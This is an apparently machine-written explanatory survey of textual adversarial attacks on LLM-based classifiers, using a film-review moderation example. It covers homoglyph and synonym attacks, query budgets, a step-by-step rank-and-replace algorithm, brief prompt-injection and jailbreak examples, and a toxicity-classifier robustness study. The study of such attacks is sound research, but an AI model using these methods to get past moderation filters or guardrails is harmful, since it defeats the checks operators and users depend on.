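# Textual adversarial attacks on applications built on large language model services

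## Text classifiers built on language model services, and what it means to attack one

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Many organisations now build classifiers on large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. An LLM service is an LLM that a provider hosts and others call over a network. An application is a product that makes a decision using the output of an LLM service or of a smaller classifier derived from a language model. A textual adversarial attack alters a text so that the classifier labels it wrongly but a human reader still understands it the same way. The alteration, called a perturbation, can range from a single character to a full rewrite. *SEP-Attack* (2026) lists content moderation, online recommendation and misinformation detection among the web applications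 that now depend on neural networks and LLMs, and somebody may gain from a wrong label in any of these.

### From a message to an action

A film festival's website might print favourable reviews on its front page and hold unfavourable ones for an editor. A visitor writes, "Two hours long, and I felt every minute." The application strips out stray formatting and pastes the review into a prompt, a block of text that opens with the operator's instruction to answer with the single word "favourable" or "unfavourable". The LLM service splits the prompt into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number, since the model can only calculate with numbers. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. "Unfavourable" has the highest probability, so the service returns it, and a rule in the application's code moves the review to the editor's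 queue. The visitor sees only that the review has not appeared.

Cleaning, classification and action form a pipeline, a chain of processing stages that produces one decision. Many pipelines have more stages than the festival's. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) outlines a system in which an intermediary program passes the user's query to the model, a retrieval component adds outside documents, and guardrails screen both the input and the output.

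Operators set up the classifying stage in three main ways. The festival has chosen the quickest, prompting a general-purpose LLM service without training anything. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) covers attacks on two 2024 models in this role, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B, on four sensitive classification tasks. An operator with labelled reviews can instead fine-tune a model through the service by uploading the reviews as examples. The provider continues the model's training on them and hosts the result. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay with the provider. The third way is to download a small pre-trained language model such as Google's BERT, train it on the festival's own reviews and run it on the festival's own machine. This classifier is cheap per message and needs no prompt, but anyone can download its starting parameters.

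Sharing a model also creates risk when the model is hosted. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, points out that a weakness in one widely used model can affect many of the applications built on it.

### The definition

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a text, $y$ its correct label, and suppose that $f(x) = y$, so that the classifier gets the original right. Let $S(x)$ be the set of all texts that keep the meaning of $x$. An adversarial example is a text $x'$ such that

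$$x' \in S(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y.$$

Because $x'$ has the same meaning as $x$, $y$ is still the correct label, and the classifier's output is wrong. If $S(x)$ contains no text that the classifier mislabels in this way, the classifier is robust at $x$.

The hard part is defining $S(x)$. Without the restriction to $S(x)$ the problem is trivial, because the visitor could replace the complaint with praise and the classifier would correctly call it favourable. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about adversarial attacks in general. With images, researchers usually limit how far the pixel values may move, so that nobody notices the change. Text has no equivalent of a slightly darker pixel because words are discrete, and the number of changed characters is a poor guide to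 meaning. "Now worth seeing" and "not worth seeing" differ by one letter, while a good paraphrase may share hardly a word with its original.

Each study therefore replaces $S(x)$ with a practical test. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, accept a rewrite only if its measured similarity to the original reaches a threshold, a yes-or-no check finds the core assertion unchanged, and the result is grammatical and readable. Researchers dispute how well such tests match readers' judgement. Bethany and colleagues also let $f$ stand for an entire fact-checking pipeline, including the evidence search. The definition applies unchanged, but the attacker can no longer tell which stage went wrong.

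### Other attacks, and ordinary mistakes

Suppose the visitor leaves the review's wording unchanged but adds a sentence asking whoever sorts the reviews to file this one as favourable. If the model follows that request, the visitor has carried out a prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party, and they attribute the weakness to LLMs receiving instructions and data through a single channel. An injection and an adversarial example would leave the same wrong label in the festival's records, so the festival could not distinguish them by counting errors. Their causes differ, however. An injection requires a model that follows instructions, while adversarial examples also exist for a small classifier that only outputs two probabilities and has no instructions to override.

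A jailbreak aims at output that the provider has tried to prevent, such as dangerous advice. Shayegani and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, which draw out unsafe text, from attacks on classifiers, which induce an error. Jailbreak output has no correct label to be compared with, so researchers score jailbreaks using collections of harmful requests and a judge that decides whether the model complied. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) therefore reviews the two literatures separately. The techniques overlap more than the goals do. Vassilev and colleagues list swapped synonyms and altered characters among the ways to jailbreak a chatbot. Their discussion of adversarial text also includes an attack whose goal makes it a jailbreak: a picture made of keyboard characters replaces a forbidden word, and the chatbot then supplies harmful information. A guardrail that sorts requests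 into allowed and forbidden is itself a text classifier, so a disguised request that it wrongly lets through is an adversarial example against it, whatever the main model does next.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, and the damage stays in the model. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. An adversarial example doesn't change the model, so it doesn't affect how other texts are labeled.

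Ordinary typing errors can also change a label, but they are much less likely to do so than errors chosen by an attacker. If a slip at exactly one position in a 200-character review would change the label, a single random slip has a 1 in 200 chance of landing there. An attacker who can try each position in turn is certain to find it within 200 attempts. A classifier can therefore do very well on naturally misspelled text and badly under attack.

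### What the attacker knows and sees

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Here the attacker controls only the text of a message. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. When there are only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same. Often the attacker benefits from only one kind of error. A spammer, for example, wants spam to pass the filter but has no use for a filter that blocks legitimate mail. In fact-checking, both kinds of error can be useful to an attacker. Bethany and colleagues consider the author of a false claim who wants the verdict "true" and the propagandist who wants a true report marked "false". They assume that both know the correct label, which is a safe assumption for someone who invented the claim.

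In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how much each small change in the model's numerical input would change its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and justify studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. Some attacks fall between the two. For instance, an attacker may know the parameters as they were before fine-tuning, which is likely when the target is a small classifier built on a public model. Outsiders normally cannot obtain the parameters of a proprietary hosted model.

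Black-box attackers also differ in the feedback they receive. With score feedback, the attacker sees the model's probabilities and can tell when a change helps, for example by lowering the probability of "unfavourable" from 98% to 81%. With label feedback, the attacker sees only the final label, so a change that almost worked looks the same as one that did nothing. Some LLM services return probabilities to their customers, but the festival's visitor is not a customer and has label feedback at best.

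The query budget is the number of times the attacker may submit text to the target. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number in a laboratory, but a website would probably notice hundreds of near-identical reviews from one visitor. Bethany and colleagues allow ten queries per claim because commercial services limit request rates and charge for each call.

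An attacker can also prepare an attack without querying the target. The attacker searches for adversarial examples against a surrogate model, which the attacker controls, and relies on transfer, the success of an adversarial example against a model it was not made for. *SEP-Attack* uses several surrogates at once and includes tests on commercial interfaces from Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud. An even easier approach is possible against the festival, because a visitor who guesses which LLM service the website uses can open an account there, write a similar prompt and practise in private.

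### Measures

Suppose an evaluator has 100 texts with known correct labels, and the classifier labels 90 of them correctly. The evaluator attacks those 90 and finds adversarial examples for 45, leaving 45 that the classifier still labels correctly.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered text, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Robust accuracy is accuracy on text that somebody has attacked, here 45 out of 100, or 45%. The attack success rate counts only texts that the classifier had right to begin with, because an attacker has nothing to do where the label is already wrong:

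$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{90 - 45}{90} = 50\%.$$

It follows that robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, in this case 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Because attack success rate and robust accuracy have different denominators, an attack success rate reported without clean accuracy can make a poor classifier look robust. A second classifier might label 60 of the 100 texts correctly before the attack and 45 after it. Its attack success rate would be 15 out of 60, or 25%, half that of the first classifier. Its robust accuracy would be the same 45%, but it would be far less accurate on unaltered text.

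Robust accuracy also depends on the attack. A figure of 45% means that one method, with one query budget and one test for $S(x)$, failed on 45 texts. A better method or a larger budget might succeed on some of those, so the figure is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers attacked text classifiers before researchers had a theory of such attacks. They inserted innocent words into their messages and broke up telltale ones with punctuation, and when filters adapted, they switched to new tricks. In January 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning filter could be used to defeat another by learning which words to add. Later that year, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary who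 changes a message $x$ into $x'$ and incurs a penalty for the change.

They worked it out for naive Bayes, then a popular type of spam filter, which treats words as independent pieces of evidence and adds them up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legitimate})}.$$

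Each word $x_i$ contributes a fixed weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if its total weight exceeds a threshold. The adversary does best by choosing the changes that bring the total down to the threshold with the least loss to itself, and making them only if it gains more by getting through. Dalvi and colleagues observed that a spammer will not alter an email so far that it no longer helps to sell the product. This limit, set by the attacker's own interest, is an early counterpart of $S(x)$.

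Their adversary knew the filter perfectly. In 2005 Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. The same year, their *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* measured how much such learning helps an attacker. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but fits them differently, on messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. An attacker with no feedback could get half of the blocked spam past either filter, an attack success rate of 50%, by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages and see how the filter labeled them needed 30 words for the same success rate. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because so much spam already contained random words that they had become a sign of it. The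 maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, but it also had more words with extreme weights, which Lowd and Meek took as a sign that it was more vulnerable to attack.

Interest widened in 2013, when two groups, one under Battista Biggio and one under Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to find small changes that misled classifiers, including neural networks. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples". The method worked on images but did not carry over directly to text, because one word can't be changed gradually into another. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang misled neural reading-comprehension systems by adding distracting sentences to the passages. Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues published *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* in 2018, which *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025)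 cites. By then, neural classifiers had made attacks less convenient than they were for spammers facing naive Bayes filters, in which a word has the same weight in every message. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so no list of weights shows in advance which change will alter the label.

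## Why a change that readers overlook can change the label

An adversarial example exists when a reader and a classifier respond to different properties of the same text. The classifier processes tokens rather than letters, and it has learned whatever patterns happened to predict the label in training. It also receives little of the layout and context that a reader uses. An attacker can choose, from millions of wordings, the one that the classifier handles worst.

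### Familiar words and rare fragments

A reader who sees "doctro" in a film review takes it for "doctor". A language model receives only tokens, which a program called a tokeniser picks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by repeatedly joining symbols that often appear side by side in a large sample of text, so common words become single tokens and unusual strings stay in pieces. In GPT-4o's vocabulary "doctor" is one token, but "doctro" splits into "doct" and "ro", as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues show in *TokSuite* (2025). The model learns the vector for "doctor" from many sentences about doctors, and the vectors for "doct" and "ro" from whatever other strings contain those pieces. Some pieces hardly ever occur. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "sembly", a token left behind when "assembly"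 is misspelt.

Homoglyphs have the same effect without any visible misspelling. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a" but has a different character code, so the tokeniser cannot match the word to its usual token. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested homoglyphs on a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of BERT. When they replaced 5% of the characters, about 14 per text, the detector missed 13% of the machine-written texts. It missed 41% when they replaced 20% of the characters, and replacing more did not increase that share. Changing the letters back before tokenisation reduced the share missed to 2%, which is good evidence that the character codes caused the errors.

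Altıntaş and colleagues measured how much depends on the tokeniser. They trained fourteen models of about one billion parameters that differed only in their tokenisers, then gave them easy multiple-choice questions in original and altered form. In English, homoglyphs reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 11% of its original level, typing errors by 15%, and decorative characters such as letters in circles by 53%. Model size made little difference. Across all the alterations, three otherwise similar models with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy. Native speakers had written the alterations to resemble everyday variation, so an attacker who selected alterations for their effect could expect to do more damage. An alteration can also cause errors without splitting a word into fragments. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number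 of days in a week is" made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, although both words are single tokens.

Larger instruction-tuned models handle unusual fragments well when the spelling stays intact. The same string can usually be split in many ways, such as "cat" into "c" and "at". *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three 2024 models on random splits absent from their training. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. The models lost more on multiple-choice questions, which they had to answer at once, than on questions that let them write freely. An application that asks for a one-word label also requires an immediate answer, so its model is more exposed to this loss. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) tracked OLMo-2-7B's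 internal numbers during training. In most layers, the numbers for alternative splits moved closer to those for the normal split, though a gap remained. In the final layer, the gap grew.

Large models can also recover a disguised word when the context determines what it must be. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a familiar textbook question that had homoglyphs in nearly every position. They then added an arbitrary factor of 7 to the question and replaced the 7 with a look-alike that the models did not recognise. ChatGPT dropped the factor and proved the textbook version. The score in "I give it a 3" is just as hard to recover, because nothing else in the sentence predicts it.

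### Cues that predicted the label in training

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters until its labels match those in the training data. Any pattern that helps will do, whether or not a person would accept it as a reason. Take a small sentiment classifier that adds up word weights, as the early spam filters did, and converts the total $z$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

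The classifier starts from a constant, called the bias, of +0.3. A visitor writes "Dull and overlong." The word "dull" has a weight of −1.2, "overlong" has −0.5, and "and" counts for nothing, so

$$z = 0.3 - 1.2 - 0.5 = -1.4, \qquad P(\text{positive}) \approx 0.20.$$

The visitor changes the review to "Unexciting and lengthy." Suppose "unexciting" was rare in the training reviews, so its weight stayed near zero at −0.2, and "lengthy" turned up fairly often in praise of epics, which gave it +0.1. Now

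$$z = 0.3 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, \qquad P(\text{positive}) \approx 0.55,$$

and the label becomes "positive". A reader still learns that the film is boring and too long. Neither swap would have been enough alone: changing only "dull" gives a probability of 0.40, and changing only "overlong" gives 0.31. With label feedback, an attacker would see no progress until both were in place.

A pattern may be common in a neural network's training data without affecting the trained network. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested directly whether patterns affected a classifier. They had an LLM propose surface patterns and kept those that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then removed each pattern from sample texts while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, the classifier had been using the pattern.

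One test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation in the second sentence is a well-known cue for "contradicts". Of the ten patterns tested, nine affected BERT's predictions and six affected RoBERTa's. The remaining pattern affected neither, although it raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data. On a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, all ten patterns tested affected both models, and six of them involved words for groups of people.

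On film reviews, by contrast, BERT used none of the thirteen sentiment cues that Ravuru and Srivastava could test, and removing them moved its probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. The calculation above therefore describes a linear classifier better than BERT's typical behaviour. But an attacker would choose edits to mislead BERT, which GPT-4o was not trying to do.

Reliance on cues persists in much larger and newer models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the MNLI pairs. People in earlier studies had found many such pairs difficult or impossible to label. Every system that answered directly, from a fine-tuned RoBERTa to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept 36–72% of its advantage over guessing. The same systems kept only 14–29% on ANLI, a similar collection written to fool strong models, which therefore has fewer cues. GPT-4o,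 for example, kept 56% on MNLI and 26% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, showed a smaller gap, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items from each.

The models might have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also wrote 368 pairs based on text published after 1 September 2026. All eight LLMs again coped better with the loss of nouns when the pairs followed MNLI's style than when the pairs lacked its cues. Deleting the small grammatical words that carry the cues reversed the advantage. These experiments destroyed the meaning but left many labels unchanged, whereas an attacker wants to keep the meaning and change the label. Both are possible when a label depends partly on words that readers barely notice.

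### The average case and the worst case

Suppose ten words in a review have six options each, the original word and five synonyms. The number of variants is

$$6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176.$$

A classifier that correctly labels 99.99% of 60 million synonym-substituted variants of a text still gets about 6,000 wrong, and an attacker needs only one. An evaluator who tried 100 variants at random would have a 99% chance of finding no error. An attacker who also chose at random would need about 10,000 attempts on average, so practical attacks use the classifier's responses to decide which variant to try next. This calculation overstates the number of usable errors if some variants no longer mean the same as the original, since ten small shifts in meaning can add up to a large one. Errors also tend to cluster, which can make them easier to find. If a single synonym causes most of the 6,000, the attacker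 may find it within a few queries.

Tests that apply a few fixed edits can make a classifier look safer than it is. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tested a spam filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on messages edited with mild word substitutions, extra spaces and a short harmless phrase. The filter's spam probabilities generally stayed high, but *Evasion Attacks* warns against concluding that such filters withstand attacks in general.

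Longer searches find more errors in the same classifier. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a small network labelled 91.57% of unaltered texts correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.22% under an attack that used about 27 queries per text, to 73.93% under one that used 114, and to 56.89% under one that used 204. The last attack also changed 13% of the words, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two, so the number of queries does not fully explain the differences. The attack with the fewest queries changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in one text, which altered a fact, so some of the counted successes may not be adversarial examples.

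Replacing one word is often enough to change the label. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) found that most successful attacks on three kinds of misinformation classifier, including BERT and RoBERTa, replaced a single word. But some classifiers rely on so many words that no single one matters much. When Creanga and Dinu tried to mislead their detector by swapping one word at a time, they found no worthwhile swap in 49 of 50 texts. The homoglyphs that defeated the same detector disrupted tokens throughout the text.

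### Layout and context

A reader sees text laid out on a two-dimensional page, but a language model receives it as a single sequence of tokens. A reader recognises "d u l l" as a word, while the tokeniser may split it into four separate letters. If a review has praise in one column and complaints in another, the sentences may run together in an order that nobody would read once the festival's application has stripped out the formatting. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) notes that moderation systems work mainly on tokens and capture spacing and arrangement only in part.

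Readers can also draw on knowledge that the submitted text doesn't contain. A visitor could replace "dull" with "just like the director's last film", and readers who remember that film as dull would understand the same thing. The LLM service receives only the review and the operator's instruction, so it has no basis for the intended label unless its training covered that film and its reception.

Giving the model a picture of the page recovers some of the layout. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, are good at transcribing words, but *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) reports that four leading models misidentified the font, size and style of words they had transcribed correctly. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues made 300 images in which sharply outlined text lay over other text in soft shading. People could read both texts. At high resolution,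 most of the six recent commercial models tested read the outlined text almost as well as people did but almost never extracted the whole shaded text. When the images were small, the outlined text became illegible and the models could read the shaded text.

### What happens inside a toxicity classifier

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025, revised 2026), Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the parts of a classifier through which an attack takes effect. They made four classifiers by training BERT and RoBERTa separately on two datasets: Jigsaw, which contains comments by people, and ToxiGen, which contains GPT-3-generated statements about minority groups. They also examined Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter moderation model from Meta that answers "safe" or "unsafe".

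Their attack is white-box. It moves the input's vectors a limited distance in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then substitutes the nearest real tokens. They ran it on 7,400 texts for each of the four small classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Robust accuracy (estimate) | Points restored by zeroing one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% | 67.9% | 27–32% | 50.5 |
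| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% | 32.6% | 62–67% | 70.4 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% | 69.1% | 13–31% | 23.6 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% | 60.8% | 25–39% | 23.5 |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga measured adversarial accuracy on examples selected because the attack had worked, so their figures of 0.06% to 0.21% were almost bound to be near zero. They describe the classifiers as entirely vulnerable, but by the estimates in the table, which cover all 7,400 texts, RoBERTa still labelled well over half of the Jigsaw comments correctly under attack. The estimates are ranges because the attack success figures are shares of all the texts, and some of the successes may be texts that the classifier had already mislabelled.

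Some of the successful attacks also stretch the definition of an adversarial example. In one sample pair, the attack changed "your observations" to "your terms". The sentence is still an insult, so the correct label is unchanged, but it now criticises something different.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the weakness by switching off attention heads, the components that pass information between token positions. BERT and RoBERTa have 144 each. They set a head's output to zero and ran the attacked texts again to see whether the error depended on that head. In the RoBERTa classifier for Jigsaw, zeroing a single head raised accuracy on the attacked texts by 70.4 percentage points. When they chose heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half, the results agreed to within one point.

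The attack succeeded against Llama Guard 2 on 80.45% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts. That figure probably includes texts the model already mislabelled, since it labelled only 69.2% of a smaller sample correctly before any attack. Zeroing one of the model's 1,024 attention heads raised its accuracy on attacked texts from 3.3% to 40.6%, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure how this affected accuracy on unaltered text.

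The large gains on Jigsaw arise mostly because the classifier calls fewer comments toxic without the crucial head. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that this head serves mainly to detect toxicity. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic, so at least 1,832 of the 2,415 successful attacks on RoBERTa made a harmless comment look toxic. Calling fewer comments toxic corrects most of these errors. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also zeroed two heads and varied the share of toxic texts. As that share rose from 10% to 90%, the gain on attacked texts fell from 87.06 to 9.90 points, and the loss of accuracy on clean texts grew from 1.67 to 36.88 points. A classifier that always answered "not toxic" would score 90% at the lower share and 10% at the higher one. Zeroing the heads would therefore do almost nothing for an operator worried about missing toxic comments.

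The gains also varied with the group a comment mentioned. For BERT on Jigsaw, zeroing two heads restored 67.1 points overall but 49.7 on comments that mentioned Black people. Several other groups had fewer than 30 examples, too few for a reliable comparison.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared zeroing two heads with two forms of adversarial training. One shifted the input vectors along the gradient. The other added one finished adversarial example for every three unaltered texts. The table gives accuracy on successfully attacked texts, with clean accuracy in brackets.

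| Classifier | Two heads zeroed | Training with shifted vectors | Training with finished examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0% (94.7%) | 42.7% (95.0%) | 65.8% (88.7%) |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1% (93.9%) | 69.0% (94.9%) | 59.1% (83.6%) |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1% (81.4%) | 35.0% (83.2%) | 45.3% (82.9%) |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8% (85.5%) | 38.7% (86.9%) | 58.9% (86.5%) |

Zeroing heads worked best on Jigsaw, where the shortage of toxic comments favours it. On ToxiGen, training with finished examples worked best, without reducing clean accuracy. The figures for shifted vectors come from the best pass through the training data. On Jigsaw, one more pass lowered BERT's figure from 42.7% to 10.9% and RoBERTa's from 69.0% to 12.4%.

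### Real patterns or missing examples

Researchers disagree about why classifiers make such errors. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the label well but are easily disturbed and mean nothing to people. On this account, the classifier has learned a real pattern that people don't use, and the attacker alters it. The rival explanation is that the training data contained nothing like the altered text, so the classifier's output on it is close to arbitrary.

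If the attack exploits a useful pattern, as the first account holds, a classifier that stops using the pattern should lose some clean accuracy, unless other patterns carry the same information. If the problem is a gap in the training data, adding the missing kind of text should help with little loss of clean accuracy. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) complicates the first account by arguing that only some non-robust features are accidents of a dataset, and that others look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with patterns that people recognise.

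People can understand many of the useful but fragile patterns in text. Anyone can see why "never" often appears in MNLI's contradictions, and a careful reader doesn't treat the word as proof of a contradiction. The experiments by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis support the features account insofar as they trace models' reliance on such patterns to the dataset, but they give no reason to think the cue is incomprehensible to people.

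Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, start from the features account. They trained models to discard non-robust features and keep robust ones, and robust accuracy rose significantly on two film review datasets and one news dataset. Clean accuracy hardly fell, so either the discarded features were less predictive than the features account suggests, or the remaining features already contained the same information.

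Furniturewala and Zubiaga's results differ by dataset. On Jigsaw, the head that mattered most for correct labels was also the one the attack exploited, and training with finished adversarial examples lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Both findings fit the features account. On ToxiGen, the heads that mattered for correct labels were largely different from those the attack exploited, and the same training did not lower clean accuracy, as expected if it were filling a gap. In Llama Guard 2, the ten most important heads of each kind did not overlap. These results are suggestive but not decisive, because one head can carry several patterns and the Jigsaw results depend heavily on the small number of toxic comments.

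Creanga and Dinu's detector has both kinds of weakness. Its scores rose with the variety of a text's vocabulary. This does help to identify machine-written text, since 76% of the verbs in their machine-written samples were distinct, compared with 57% in the human ones. But few readers would judge authorship that way, and the detector wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written academic abstracts. Homoglyphs defeated it because its training had not covered the resulting tokens. Replacing the homoglyphs with Latin letters nearly eliminated that failure, but would not stop the detector from flagging the abstracts.

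## Searching for small edits to characters and words

An attacker can estimate how much each word matters to a neural classifier by deleting it and measuring how much the classifier's probability changes. The attacker estimates this because a neural classifier has no list of word weights to read. Most attacks that edit characters or words build on this idea and differ mainly in where their replacements come from and how much feedback they need.

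### Rank and replace

A visitor to the film festival's website writes a 20-word review: "The plot is dull, the jokes are tired and the ending drags on long after the audience has stopped caring." Suppose the visitor has score feedback, and the classifier gives "unfavourable" a probability of 96%. The common algorithm then works as follows.

1. Submit the original text $x$ and note the probability of its correct label $y$.
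2. Delete each word $w_i$ in turn, submit what is left, and rank the words by how far the probability falls:

$$I(w_i) = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x \text{ without } w_i).$$

3. Take the highest-ranked word and list possible replacements for it.
4. Discard replacements that break the grammar or take the text too far from the original on an automatic measure of similarity.
5. Submit the text with each remaining replacement and keep the one that lowers the probability most.
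6. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to step 3 with the next word in the ranking.

Suppose "dull", "tired" and "drags" rank highest. Replacing "dull" with "flat" lowers the probability to 78%, then replacing "tired" with "stale" lowers it to 61%, and replacing "drags" with "lingers" lowers it to 44%. The label changes to "favourable", although the review is as negative as before.

The visitor has spent 1 query on the original, 20 on the ranking and, with eight replacements tried at each of three words, 24 on the replacements, or 45 in all. The checks in step 4 cost no queries because they run on the visitor's own computer. For a text of $n$ words, with $k$ replacements tried at each of $m$ words, the total is

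$$Q = 1 + n + mk.$$

Bethany and colleagues allow ten queries per claim, which would run out halfway through the ranking. Real attacks often need more than 45 queries. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *LBA* that TextFooler, a well-known attack of this type, needed about 110 queries on film reviews averaging 20 words and 733 on reviews averaging 215.

The ranking can underrate words whose effects overlap. If "dull" and "tired" both push the classifier toward the same label, deleting either one changes the output little because the other remains, so both may rank low. The search is also greedy. It fixes each replacement before moving to the next and never revisits earlier ones, so it can miss a pair of changes that would work only together.

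### Where the replacements come from

HotFlip (2018) requires white-box access and uses gradients to choose its edits. Let $e$ be the vector of the current character or word, $e'$ the vector of a possible replacement, and $L$ the classifier's error. The effect of the swap is roughly

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx \nabla_e L \cdot (e' - e).$$

One gradient calculation therefore estimates the effect of every possible swap at every position, without submitting any of them. The estimate is rough, because replacing one word with another is rarely a small change. HotFlip also puts few limits on the replacement. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) criticises methods of this kind for allowing any word in the vocabulary to replace any other, which often changes the text's meaning.

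DeepWordBug and TextBugger, both from 2018, can attack a model using only its output scores. DeepWordBug ranks the words by importance and misspells the top ones. TextBugger also tries replacing whole words, and keeps whichever edit works best. A misspelling keeps the meaning as long as the reader recognises the word, and it often splits a familiar token into rare fragments.

TextFooler (2020) replaces important words with synonyms, which it finds by comparing word vectors. Ordinary word vectors place words used in similar contexts close together, so antonyms such as "good" and "bad" also end up close. Attackers therefore use "counter-fitted" vectors, adjusted using a dictionary to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. When Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on short film reviews, it succeeded on 14% of them within 50 queries, 52% within 100 and 73% within 150. With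 the 150-query limit, it changed about 15% of the words.

A word vector of this kind is the same in every sentence, even when the word's meaning changes. "Experienced" means "skilled" in "experienced sales rep" but "encountered" in "what I've experienced here". BERT-Attack (2020) deals with this by using a masked language model, which is trained to fill in gaps. As *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes it, the attack hides a word, uses BERT to predict what could stand there, and makes replacements in order of importance until the label flips or it reaches a set maximum. CLARE, from the same year as BERT-Attack, uses RoBERTa to fill the gaps and can also insert a new word or merge two neighbouring words into one.

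A word that fits the context may not mean the same as the word it replaces. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, BAE, another attack built on BERT, changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of film-making to "a short, naturally dramatic piece". Wang and colleagues instead took the nearest neighbours of the vectors that BERT computes for a word in its sentence, so that "experienced" yields "skilled" or "encountered" depending on context. Using gradients to guide the choice, they cut BERT's accuracy on five-star restaurant and business reviews from 70.6% to 2.4% while replacing fewer than 5% of the words.

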